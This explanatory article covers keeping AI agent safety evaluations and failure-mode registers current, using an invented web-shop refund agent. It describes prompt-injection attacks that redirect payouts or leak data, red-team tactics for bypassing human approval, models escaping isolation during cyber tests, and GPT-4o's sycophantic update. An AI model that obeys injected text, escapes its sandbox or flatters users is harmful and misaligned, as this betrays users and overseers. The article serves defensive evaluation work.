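# Keeping safety evaluations and failure-mode records current as AI agents change

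## What a safety evaluation of an agent describes

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the basic loop, in which software called the harness passes a request to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result to the model, and repeats. A language model on its own only produces text, but the harness lets it search files, run code or move money. NIST, the US federal standards agency, uses much the same definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools.

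Developers and the organisations that deploy agents test them for ways they can go wrong, and use the results to decide what an agent may do. A result describes the agent on the day of the test. Agents rarely stay the same for long, because providers replace models, sometimes without notice, and the teams that run agents rewrite instructions, connect new tools and adjust safeguards. Test results that were accurate when recorded can therefore be a poor guide to the agent now in use.

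### An invented example: the refund agent

The following agent and its figures are invented. A web shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders, issue refunds of up to 100 euros and send email. A check on the payment server rejects any larger refund the agent requests.

The shop's team has tested for two failure modes. A failure mode is a named way in which the agent can go wrong, described precisely enough to test for. The first is that a refund above 100 euros goes through. A description such as "careless with money" would be too vague to test. The second is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads while working, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in the safety report it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. A user asks an agent to summarise an email,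 and the email contains hidden text with an instruction to send recent internal messages to an outsider. In the web shop, the hidden text might be in a customer's message or in the notes on an order.

An evaluation puts the agent into a prepared situation and scores what happens. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines the parts of an evaluation. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. The transcript records everything during the trial, while the outcome is the state of the world afterwards. For example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

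The refund team ran 300 prompt-injection attempts, 6 of which succeeded, and 300 attempts to get a refund above the limit, none of which succeeded. The team stored these results, with the configuration and date they apply to, as a baseline for comparison with later results.

| Test (invented) | Attempts | Successes | What the count supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 300 | 6 | a rate between about 0.7% and 4.3% |
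| Refund above 100 euros | 300 | 0 | a rate below about 1% |

An evaluation that finds no failures only puts an upper bound on the agent's failure rate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives this bound as 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*) for *n* independent trials without a failure, at confidence *c*. At 95% confidence, it takes 299 such trials to bound the rate below 1% and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the agent encounters in use, and 300 variations on a dozen attack ideas would satisfy neither condition very well.

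A policy is a written rule about what the agent may do, or about what evidence must exist before it runs. The shop's policy is that the agent refunds no more than 100 euros. A control is a mechanism that prevents, limits or detects a failure, such as the check on the shop's payment server. The agent's instructions may also state the refund rule, but they don't enforce it, because the model may fail to follow them. Gertler and colleagues classify such guidance as context that the model sees. Sources differ in how broadly they define controls. NIST includes training a model to resist injected instructions among the possible controls, while Srivastava reserves the term "deployment control" for mechanisms outside the model's own judgement.

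Srivastava also separates a failure from a harm, since a control can stop a failure before it reaches anyone. His paper works through a refund agent too, likewise with made-up numbers. In 3 of 20 scenarios a planted note led his agent to request a refund above the threshold. After the addition of an independent server-side check, attacks still produced such requests, but none of 60 forced attempts ended in a payment. Someone who counts requests and someone who counts payments would report very different rates for that agent, and both would be right. (Nobody has yet validated the framework in practice, as Srivastava states himself.)

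### Why the model's name is not enough

A safety evaluation of an agent tests a configuration, meaning everything that fixes the agent's behaviour at a given time: its model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, retrieval sources (the documents or databases from which it draws information), safeguards and settings. People usually attribute the result to the model alone, for example by saying that a particular model resists injection.

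Anthropic's report on Opus 5 shows how much test results for the same model can vary with its safeguards. The company tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, with injection attacks in 129 browser environments, making ten attempts in each. With extended thinking (a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts) and no additional safeguards, 31.5% of the attempts succeeded. With the strongest safeguards, only one attempt succeeded, or 0.08%. Customers would not encounter the setup that produced the higher figure, because the product in which Anthropic ran the test always has at least one layer of protection against injection.

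Settings also affect the results, in ways a team could not guess. Without safeguards, turning extended thinking off lowered the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 17.8%, but raised the success rate of attacks in coding environments from 7.03% to 17.44%.

Changing only the harness can change a result several-fold. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though with 50 tasks that means one solved task versus six. On a second benchmark, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for the purpose and 6.7% in a general one. Gertler and colleagues also report a safety result from OpenAI, which developed a new test after its models broke out of isolation during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. In preliminary runs, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the scope of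 their task could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used its production harness and instructions instead of its research set-up. This is OpenAI's own figure for one test, and Gertler and colleagues warn against treating it as a general multiplier.

*HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of 128 workflows run on 14 combinations of model and harness, found that the ranking of models by safety score changed substantially from one harness to another. This suggests that harnesses do not shift all models' scores by the same amount, so a buyer cannot assume that a ranking from one harness will hold in another. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares the attack success rates of research agents with those of the bare models inside them, and concludes that a safety test of the model cannot replace a test of the agent.

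It is much less clear which part of a harness changes the evaluation results. The AI-for-Science paper leaves the question open. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on largely the same items, directly and through three harnesses. Each harness added its own internal prompts, so the study measured the effect of each harness as a whole, prompts included. A team that changes one component can't look up the expected effect in this literature.

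### The parts of a configuration

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components. The table applies their list to the refund agent and adds the model and the systems the agent acts on, both of which their definition of a harness leaves out.

| Part | What it determines | In the refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | How the agent interprets a request and chooses an action | One version of a provider's model, with fixed settings |
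| Orchestration and planning | The order of steps, and when to stop | Find the order, decide, reply |
| Context and memory | What the model sees and what persists between sessions | The customer's message, the order record |
| Tools | The available actions | Order lookup, refund, email |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | The shop's refund rules |
| Sandboxing | Technical boundaries on files, networks and processes | No route to other company systems |
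| Permissions | What runs automatically and what needs approval | Refunds up to 100 euros run automatically |
| Verification and records | Checks on output, and logs | A log of every tool call |
| Runtime | Retries, timeouts, resumption | A failed lookup runs again |
| Surrounding systems | What an action can affect, and what can block it | Order database, payment server with its limit check |

Gertler and colleagues keep the rows for sandboxing and permissions separate because either can fail without the other. An agent can delete something it had no authority to delete without leaving its sandbox, and approval rules can't stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox. Instructions and context differ in a similar way, since an agent with correct procedures can still go wrong if it retrieves an outdated document.

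The eight components come from experience with coding agents, and their authors call the extension to other kinds of work a hypothesis. The last row is included because one of the shop's two results is about what gets past the payment server, whose check is not part of any harness. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work over many turns, accounts for factors outside the harness by treating safety as a property of a model *M* operating through a harness *H* in an environment *E*.

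### Three layers at which it can change

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to a deployed system into three layers. The model layer covers the weights, the numbers that training produces. A provider changes them by further training, by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or by quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision, which saves memory and can alter behaviour).

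The system layer contains the instructions, the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, retrieval, tool access, the computing budget for each answer, and routing, which decides which model handles a request. Changes here can matter a great deal even when the weights stay the same. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with an old set and 1.4% with an improved set. The web shop writes the instructions and chooses the tools, but the provider may run its own classifiers and routing, which the shop cannot inspect.

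The surface layer is the product through which someone reaches the model. A chatbot and a programming interface (API) can behave differently under the same model name, and so can versions run by two different hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API serves without them. Published safety reports may not cover this layer at all. Anthropic notes that its alignment tests of Opus 5 mainly cover the model, under a variety of harnesses and instructions, rather than specific products such as the Claude app.

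### What to write down

A year later, somebody at the web shop opens the file and finds "6 of 300" and "0 of 300". To make sense of the numbers that person needs a record of what the team tested and how. The newsletter essay *Version Drift* proposes an "evaluation identity record" for this purpose, without reporting a trial of it. Adapted to the refund agent, it would hold:

- the exact snapshot of the model, which is one fixed version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the service that supplied it. "GPT-5" is only the name of a family. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different version, so if the team called the model by an alias, the record needs the version behind it that day;
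- the full instructions, or a cryptographic hash of them (a fingerprint that reveals any later alteration) where the text is confidential;
- the definitions of the three tools, the permissions, and the version of the server-side check;
- the settings, including temperature (which controls randomness), reasoning mode and every safeguard that was on or off;
- the order records and other documents that the agent could read;
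- the test set, with its version, the number of distinct scenarios and the number of attempts at each;
- the scorer: what counted as a success, and the code or the judging model that decided it;
- the date, and the raw transcripts where privacy rules allow the team to keep them.

The entry on scenarios is easy to skip, but without it readers can't tell how widely the successes were spread. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 against injection in coding environments, with thinking on and no safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, though, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of them. Likewise, the shop's result of 6 of 300 would be the same whether the testers found six different weaknesses or hit one weakness six times.

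Tests also change. In the same report, Anthropic notes that some scores for older models differ from those it had published before because it had since updated the evaluation. A reader who had kept only the scores might have concluded that the models had changed. Setting the temperature to zero does not replace the record. Abraham and Bucknall point out that it reduces variation within one snapshot but does not ensure that the provider still serves that snapshot.

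Suppose the web shop has kept all of this. The provider then replaces the model behind the agent, and in the same week the team adds a tool that edits customers' bank details. The file still shows that 6 of 300 injection attempts succeeded and that none of 300 attempts to get an over-limit refund did. The team now has to work out which of these results, if either, still applies to the changed agent.

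## Recording which failure modes are measured and which are governed

The web shop's team needs to know which failures it has results for, and which it doesn't, before it can decide which results still apply with the new model and the new tool. A team can track this in a failure-mode register, which lists each failure mode with its tests, results, controls, policies and owner. The shop's register would start with two rows, over-limit refunds and prompt injection, because those are the failures the team thought to test.

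A failure mode is measured if there is a test result for it that states the configuration and the number of attempts, such as "6 of 300 attempts, on this snapshot with these tools". "We tried a few injections and it held up" doesn't count because it states neither. A failure mode is governed if a written rule covers it, a control enforces the rule, and a named person is responsible for it. A failure mode can be measured, governed, both, or neither.

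| | Example from the refund agent (invented) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured and governed | A refund above 100 euros goes through. None of 300 attempts succeeded, the payment server enforces the limit, and the head of payments owns the rule. | Nothing, while the result is current |
| Measured only | Hidden text steers the agent. 6 of 300 attempts succeeded, but no rule sets an acceptable rate and nobody has to act on the number. | A rule, a control and an owner |
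| Governed only | The agent emails one customer's order details to another. The mail server delivers only to the address on the order and the IT manager owns that rule, but nobody has tried to get round it. | Evidence that the control works |
| Neither | The agent refunds 60 euros to a customer who merely insists that the parcel never arrived. The amount is under the limit, so the server lets it pass. | Everything |

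The third row can look safer than it is. Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that, over a year of testing deployed agents, the team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. Testers wore approvers down with repeated requests or split an action into steps that each looked harmless. Srivastava therefore grades controls on four levels: the control exists, its design has been reviewed, tests have shown that it meets a threshold set in advance, or an independent party has verified those tests. In his specification, a control counts towards a claim about severe or irreversible harm only if it reaches at least the third level.

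A measured row should also show whether its result is current. After the model replacement, the shop's team should mark both rows "under review" until someone decides whether the results still hold.

### What an entry contains

Srivastava keeps harms and evidence in separate records. The harm record covers who is affected, how severely, how widely and whether the harm can be reversed, and the evidence record covers the test, configuration, date, owner and uncertainty. The entry below, which is entirely invented, combines the two records for over-limit refunds.

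| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and name | FM-01, refund above the limit |
| Description | The payment system completes a refund of more than 100 euros that the agent requested |
| Ways it could happen | Hidden instruction in a message; persuasion by the customer; agent misreads an amount |
| Harm | The shop loses money; moderate; partly recoverable |
| Test | 300 attempts, 30 scenarios with 10 attempts each, test set version 3; scored from the payment ledger, not from the agent's reply |
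| Highest acceptable rate, set before the test | 1% |
| Result | 0 of 300 payments; rate below about 1% at 95% confidence |
| Requests that reached the control | 11, all rejected |
| Status | Supported, for the configuration below |
| Configuration and date | Model snapshot, hash of the instructions, three tools, limit check version 2; 12 March 2026 |
| Who tested | The team that runs the agent |
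| Control | Limit check on the payment server; design reviewed |
| Policy | Refund policy, clause 4 |
| Owner | Head of payments |
| Next review | 12 September 2026, or earlier if a listed component changes |
| Current? | Under review since the model replacement |

The row for requests that reached the control shows that in 289 of the 300 attempts the agent never asked for an over-limit refund, so the server had nothing to reject. The server rejected the other 11 requests, but by the formula for failure-free trials, that shows only that it lets through fewer than about 24% of over-limit requests. Much of the clean result therefore comes from how rarely the old model made such requests, and a new model may make them more often. The team could test the check directly by sending over-limit requests to a test copy of the payment server, as Srivastava does in his worked example. It could also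 read the check's code, since a comparison of two numbers is much easier to verify than a language model.

The record includes a field for who did the testing because people who build a system may test it leniently. Srivastava distinguishes four degrees of independence, from the operating team to an outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome.

### Why "unresolved" does not mean "safe"

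The status in the entry takes one of four values, which Srivastava defines in R-BED:

- *Supported* means that adequate evidence backs the claim, for the versions, conditions and period tested and no others. If the claim is about a failure rate, the team must set the highest acceptable rate before the test, and the upper confidence bound must not exceed it.
- *Refuted* means that evidence shows a violation of a required condition or control.
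- *Unresolved* means that crucial evidence is missing, too thin or of doubtful quality.
- *Not applicable* requires a written justification that someone else can review.

His invented refund agent shows how a test with no failures can still leave the result unresolved. The acceptable rate for a small pilot was 10%. Testers forced 25 over-limit requests, and none ended in a payment. But the upper end of the 95% interval was 13.7%, above the threshold (he uses a two-sided interval here, slightly wider than the one-sided bound given earlier). A server that let through one forced request in ten would still block all 25 about 7% of the time. Nobody had tested how quickly staff would notice a breach, either. After a new control and 60 further trials without a payment, the upper end fell to 6.0% and the status changed to supported.

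Setting the threshold before the test also matters for the web shop's injection result. The upper bound was 4.3%, which supports the claim at a threshold of 5% but leaves it unresolved at 1%. A team that sets the threshold after seeing the result can always choose 5% so that the claim is supported. If the shop claims that hidden text can never steer the agent, no success rate is acceptable, and a single successful injection refutes the claim.

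An unresolved row is easy to misread because a safe agent and an untested one both have no recorded failures. Srivastava's rules forbid full deployment while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, and they also treat a lack of reports from an unmonitored part of the system as unresolved. In his example, the agent gets a 30-day pilot on 5% of tickets because there is no evidence yet from real operation that it obeys the absolute ban on unauthorised refunds.

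A public software package implements part of the specification, but nobody has tested whether two reviewers would assign the same status to the same evidence, or whether teams can keep such records at a tolerable cost. Srivastava lists both as open hypotheses and concedes that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

### What the register takes from safety engineering

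Engineers kept similar records long before language models existed. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part of a system can fail and work out what would follow. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in aerospace, the car industry and medical devices, and cites a US military procedure for it from 1980. Safety engineers also keep hazard logs, which start from dangerous situations instead of failing parts. They record what people have done about each hazard and who is responsible for it, and they stay in use while the system operates. A team identifies the entries in an agent register much as it would in an FMEA, and maintains them much as it would in a hazard log.

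Teams using FMEA usually rate each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, commonly from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means that existing checks would probably miss the failure. Many teams then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the shop's team rates a leak of another customer's address at 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 4 for detection, and a wrong delivery date at 3, 6 and 4. Both products are 72, although one failure is a privacy breach and the other a nuisance. The problem is that the ratings are ranks. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no defined meaning. Small disagreements about ratings can also have very different effects on the product. Raising the leak's occurrence rating by one point increases its score from 72 to 108, while raising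 its severity by one point increases it only to 80.

Srivastava combines ordinal ratings through ordered rules and forbids multiplying them. The first rule gives top monitoring priority to any failure with serious consequences if its controls lack measured effectiveness, its evidence is stale or unresolved, or it might be detected too late. The ratings are still judgements, but anyone who disagrees can see which rule produced the ranking.

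Occurrence is especially hard to rate when the failure depends on an attacker, because attackers respond to defences. OWASP, an open-source security community, ran into this problem when it compiled its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that expert votes made up 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 real incidents made up the other 25%. Prompt injection stayed in first place even though few of the incidents involved it. OWASP attributes this to organisations working so hard to block it that few successful attacks reach the public databases. A team that took its occurrence ratings from those databases would give injection a low score and might then cut the defences that keep the count low.

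### A trial of FMEA-style triage

Boston and colleagues used severity ratings from this tradition to sort failures that monitoring had already found. Their agent audited synthetic company accounts. They prepared 120 bundles of ten documents each, of which 20 bundles were clean and 100 contained one planted error each. They ran the agent 220 times, including on a clean and a faulty version for each of 100 companies. The agent had two known defects. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and its component for comparing documents received nothing to compare.

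Monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage rules sent the 10,210 rated "marginal" to automated tracking and the 243 rated "critical" to people, which cut the number of findings an analyst has to read by a factor of 43.

That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Of the 243 critical findings, 220 came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden system files as documents and so expected 20 documents when there were 10. The other 23 were about the agent. The full method rates probability and exposure as well as severity, but the experiment used severity alone because a single synthetic system gave no basis for rating the other two. The final counts also exactly match the severity suggested for each monitor, so sorting a finding amounted to looking up which monitor had raised it.

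Runs with a planted error produced the same findings as clean runs, because the agent's own defects masked any effect of the error. The study therefore shows that severity rules can shorten a reading list, but not whether they keep the right items on it. The null result also shows that an agent with a broken component can return the same test score whether or not the failure of interest is present, so the team should repair the component before recording the score in a register as a measurement.

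### Where the rows come from

No team can think of every failure unaided, and several organisations publish lists to start from. Microsoft's red team built the first edition of its taxonomy in April 2025 from an FMEA of existing and expected agents, according to the abstract of Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*. The second edition, from June 2026, adds seven categories. Microsoft advises readers to ask, for each category, whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. For the refund agent, the answers might look like this.

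| New category (Microsoft, 2026) | What happens | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A third-party tool or template contains instructions that alter the agent's behaviour | Applies if an outside firm supplies the order lookup |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent | Applies: a note presents a payout as a step in the returns procedure |
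| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or false permissions | Not applicable: there is one agent |
| Visual attack | Text or images on a screen contain instructions that people overlook | Not applicable: the agent does not operate a screen |
| Session contamination | Early input biases later steps without setting off any single check | Applies: a false claim in the first message becomes an accepted fact |
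| Abuse of MCP or plugins | An attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools | Applies if the shop connects its tools this way |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | Applies: it tells a customer which amounts need no approval |

Microsoft's announcement uses terms such as "high frequency" to describe how often its testers met these failures, but gives no counts. Its testers' reports are a good reason for the shop to add a row, but they don't provide a result to enter there.

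OWASP keeps a separate list for agents, which it released in December 2025 as the 2026 edition, after input from over 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). When the list for language-model applications came out in August 2026, its project leads still referred readers to the agentic list for any model that has tools, memory and effects of its own. The two lists are easy to confuse, and a team with an agent would be using the wrong one if it took its rows only from the newer list.

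*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, cites the paper's finding that roughly one in three failures came from agents miscoordinating, for example by withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. The report adds a glossary of failure modes that arise between agents, both within one organisation and across several.

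The Gradient Institute changed its failure categories within a year. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) named six failure modes, including conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors. The 2026 report reclassifies conformity bias as a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes failure more likely, and calls the corresponding failure "false consensus". It also reclassifies reliance on similar models and conflicting incentives between agents as risk factors. A team that copied the 2025 list would have three rows that the newer report treats as circumstances to note rather than failures to test.

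Published categories also overlap. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten entries in its agentic list. If the shop used those entries as rows, its 6 successes in 300 attempts could appear six times. It would do better to define its own rows by outcomes that a test can check, such as a payment or a disclosure. Each row would have a permanent identifier and a note of the published categories it covers.

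### When the list goes out of date

The shop's new tool lets the agent edit customers' bank details. An attacker can now hide an instruction that makes the agent replace a customer's account number with the attacker's, so the customer's next legitimate refund goes to the attacker. If the refund is, say, 40 euros, the payment server accepts it because the amount is under the limit. Neither existing row describes this failure, and repeating all 600 old attempts would not reveal it, because none of them checks which account received the money. The register needs a new row, with the measurement, rule and owner left blank until someone supplies them.

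Rows marked "not applicable" are also worth rechecking when a new tool goes live. If the team dismissed "agent corrupts customer records" because the agent could only read them, that reason no longer holds once the tool lets the agent change them. A reviewer can find such rows only if the register includes the reason for each status.

The first edition of Microsoft's taxonomy had no dedicated coverage of agents that operate graphical interfaces. When these agents went into production, the red team found that the agents needed their own category.

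A warning from the developer Simon Willison provides a quick check for a new tool. As Help Net Security summarises it, an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally can leak that data after a single injected instruction. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns this into a limit by allowing an agent that works without human approval at most two of the three properties. The refund agent already has all three, because it reads order records, receives messages from strangers and sends email, so under Meta's rule a person should approve its actions. The check works for data theft but would not flag the bank-details tool, which adds none of the three properties but creates a way to steal money.

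Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's available actions can grow while it runs, for instance when another organisation's agent supplies a link to a service nobody has assessed. A register that people update only when they install something can miss these additions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is a test of whether such a register would help. The case concerns a chatbot rather than an agent, and the main evidence is OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI completed the update's release in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users not only with flattery but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's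 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the deployment process. The tests OpenAI did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

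OpenAI had a written rule on sycophancy but did not measure it. Sycophancy was not governed either, since OpenAI did not formally count it as a reason to block a launch. Hallucination and deception were measured but not fully governed, because OpenAI used those evaluations more to follow overall progress than to stop a release. The company later committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to letting behavioural problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement.

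A register would have shown a blank beside a rule that OpenAI had written. The blank probably would not have changed the decision. The Model Spec covers many behaviours, so a register built from it might have contained many blanks, with nothing to single out this one. OpenAI also overruled a more direct warning from people who had used the model. To have any effect, the blank would have had to block the release or at least require a named person to accept it.

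A test would also have had to cover the finished update, in which OpenAI combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

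## What it means for a result to be stale

The web shop's register has listed both results as "under review" since the model was replaced. The results are still accurate records of the original tests. For example, 6 of 300 injection attempts succeeded in March. But it is unclear whether the team can use that count to describe the agent it runs today.

A result is stale if it was correct for the configuration tested but no longer adequately supports a claim about the current one. The same result can therefore be stale for one claim and current for another. The March test of over-limit refunds still supports claims about the payment server, which nobody has altered. But it is stale as evidence that fewer than 1% of attempts end in an over-limit payment, because that figure also depended on how rarely the old model requested one.

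A result can become stale without any test failing. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of research on validating agents, describes how an agent's memory can fill with outdated assumptions, or a tool's output can change meaning, while the pre-release results still look good. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about robots, where a new sensor or a rearranged workspace can undermine a safety claim with no obvious failure. Little research addresses the problem. Of the 262 papers in the survey, 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. That count is rough, because a second reviewer put it at 10 and only one person selected the papers.

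Staleness is also separate from the strength of the evidence. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, records how well grounded each fact is and whether its source has changed since the system extracted it. If the source has changed, the system refuses to answer from that fact, even if the fact was proven. The shop's register also records the two separately, in its "Status" and "Current?" fields. But staleness is harder to detect for a safety result than for a fact about code, because many changes to an agent don't affect a given failure rate.

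### Problems that resemble staleness

People call results "out of date" for several other reasons, and each needs a different response.

| Problem | In the web shop (invented) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The result is merely old | A year has passed, but the agent, its customers and the known attacks are the same | Confirm that nothing has changed and keep using the result |
| The result was wrong from the start | The scorer read the agent's replies and missed payments that went through | Correct the record and revisit decisions that relied on it |
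| The test is saturated | The attacks are so weak that every agent resists them | Write harder attacks |
| The test leaked into training | The new model learned the test messages and resists those, but not others | Write new messages |
| The model is retired | The provider no longer serves the March model | Keep the result as history; test the replacement |

Repeating the evaluation doesn't fix several of these problems. If the scorer misses payments, a re-run repeats the error with a newer date. Re-running a saturated or leaked test gives a current score that provides little information about the agent.

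A provider's retiring a model can make a result stale, but only because it forces the shop to switch models. The release of a newer version doesn't make the result stale while the provider still serves the old snapshot and the shop still uses it. Age alone doesn't make a result stale either, but the older the test, the more time attackers have had to invent techniques it did not include.

### The inference from the old agent to the new one

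Suppose someone at the shop says that the new agent obeys hidden text about 2% of the time. The reasoning behind this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Configuration *C* failed at rate *r* on date *t*. (The March agent obeyed hidden text in 6 of 300 attempts.)
2. The current configuration *C′* differs from *C* in known ways. (It has a new model and a fourth tool.)
3. Those differences do not matter to this failure.
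4. So *C′* fails at about rate *r*.

A result is stale when the team loses its support for the third premise, that the differences do not matter. A faulty scorer undermines the first premise instead, and a team that can't say what has changed can't state the second. In March there were no differences, so the third premise was trivially true. Since the model was replaced, the team has had no reason to believe it. Nobody has shown that the new model is worse at resisting hidden text either, and the premise may well be true, but the team can't rely on it.

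*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a general account of such inferences. A projection extends a finding from observed cases to unobserved ones, and projectibility is whether that extension is warranted for a stated purpose. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits equally well with the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue". An emerald is grue if it is examined before some future date and found green, or first examined later and found blue. Likewise, the shop's 300 attempts fit both "the agent obeys hidden text 2% of the time" and "it does so 2% of the time on the old model and 20% on the new one".

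Reynolds's remedy is to describe both ends of the projection in five fields, so that each gap between them is visible.

| Field | March test (invented) | Claim about today's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Old model, three tools | New model, four tools |
| Population of cases | Attacks written by the team | Attacks the shop will receive |
| Conditions | Test copy of the shop | Live shop |
| Outcome | Agent obeys the hidden instruction | The same |
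| Period | March | From today |

The gaps in population and conditions already existed in March, so if they are serious, the result was weak from the start. Replacing the model and adding the tool created the gap in the object. Only that gap and the passage of time can have made the result stale.

Reynolds gives an example, with invented figures, of a law firm's AI research assistant. After review by lawyers, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses contains a serious defect. That is enough to support the claim that the current assistant meets the firm's 3% limit on serious defects. Whether the assistant would still meet the limit with a later model or database is unresolved, because the firm has no observations of it after such a change.

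### Restoring support without a full re-run

According to Reynolds, warrant for a projection commonly comes from four sources: samples of the new cases, deliberate variation of a feature that might matter, background knowledge, and replication across new systems, sites or periods. Merely asserting that the old and new cases are similar can't replace any of them. For the web shop, each source suggests a way to support the third premise, or to do without it, with less work than running 600 new attempts.

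Background knowledge is most useful when a control, rather than the model's own behavior, prevents the failure. The March test did not rule out that the payment server lets through up to 24% of over-limit requests, so if the new model made such a request in half of its attempts, up to 12% of attempts could end in an over-limit payment. But if the team tests the server directly with 299 over-limit requests and it rejects them all, then fewer than about 1% get through. Assuming one request per attempt, fewer than about 1% of attempts then end in an over-limit payment, whichever model is used and however often it makes such requests.

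Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, prove a result of this kind for agents that carry out statistical tests, for example to decide whether a new product feature works. They want to limit false positives, such as approving a feature that does nothing. If every run must follow one of a fixed set of analyses, the agent's false-positive rate can't exceed that of a rule that gives a positive result whenever any of those analyses would. This bound holds for every language model, so a new model needs no new simulations as long as the permitted analyses stay the same. The drawback is that the bound is more pessimistic. In one of their examples, two tests have false-positive rates near 5% each, but an agent that tries the second whenever the first is negative has a rate of 5.87%.

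No such bound exists for the injection result, because resistance to hidden text depends largely on the model. Reynolds holds that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence after a material change to the model, although the team can often reuse its tasks and scoring rules. The team can gather this evidence without a full re-run. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) proposes a "sentinel bridge", a small set of cases that the team chooses in advance and runs on the successor model. The set should contain the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as borderline ones and important failures.

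A small set can detect only large changes. Thirty attempts would almost certainly reveal a rise in the injection rate from 2% to 50%. But if the rate had risen to 5%, about one in five sets of thirty attempts would contain no successful injection. Nobody has yet tested whether sentinel bridges predict the outcome of full re-runs, and Iacono lists this as a question for future work.

The team can use deliberate variation to test the new tool, running the same attacks on the new model with the bank-details tool connected and disconnected to see whether it changes how often the agent obeys. Replication takes longer. If the injection rate has stayed near 2% through several earlier model replacements, the team has some reason to expect it to stay there again, but the reason is weak if all the models came from one provider and shared much of their training.

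### Model age and claim currency

Iacono distinguishes model age from claim currency, which the phrase "outdated study" conflates. Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Claim currency is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models, tools or surrounding systems have changed. A study of an old model can support a current claim if the claim is about something that changes slowly.

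| Type of claim (Iacono) | Example from the web shop (invented) | Sensitivity to change |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | This model resists injection better than its rivals | High after a major new model or harness change |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | The agent refuses 3% of legitimate refunds | High when the product, its routing or its rules change |
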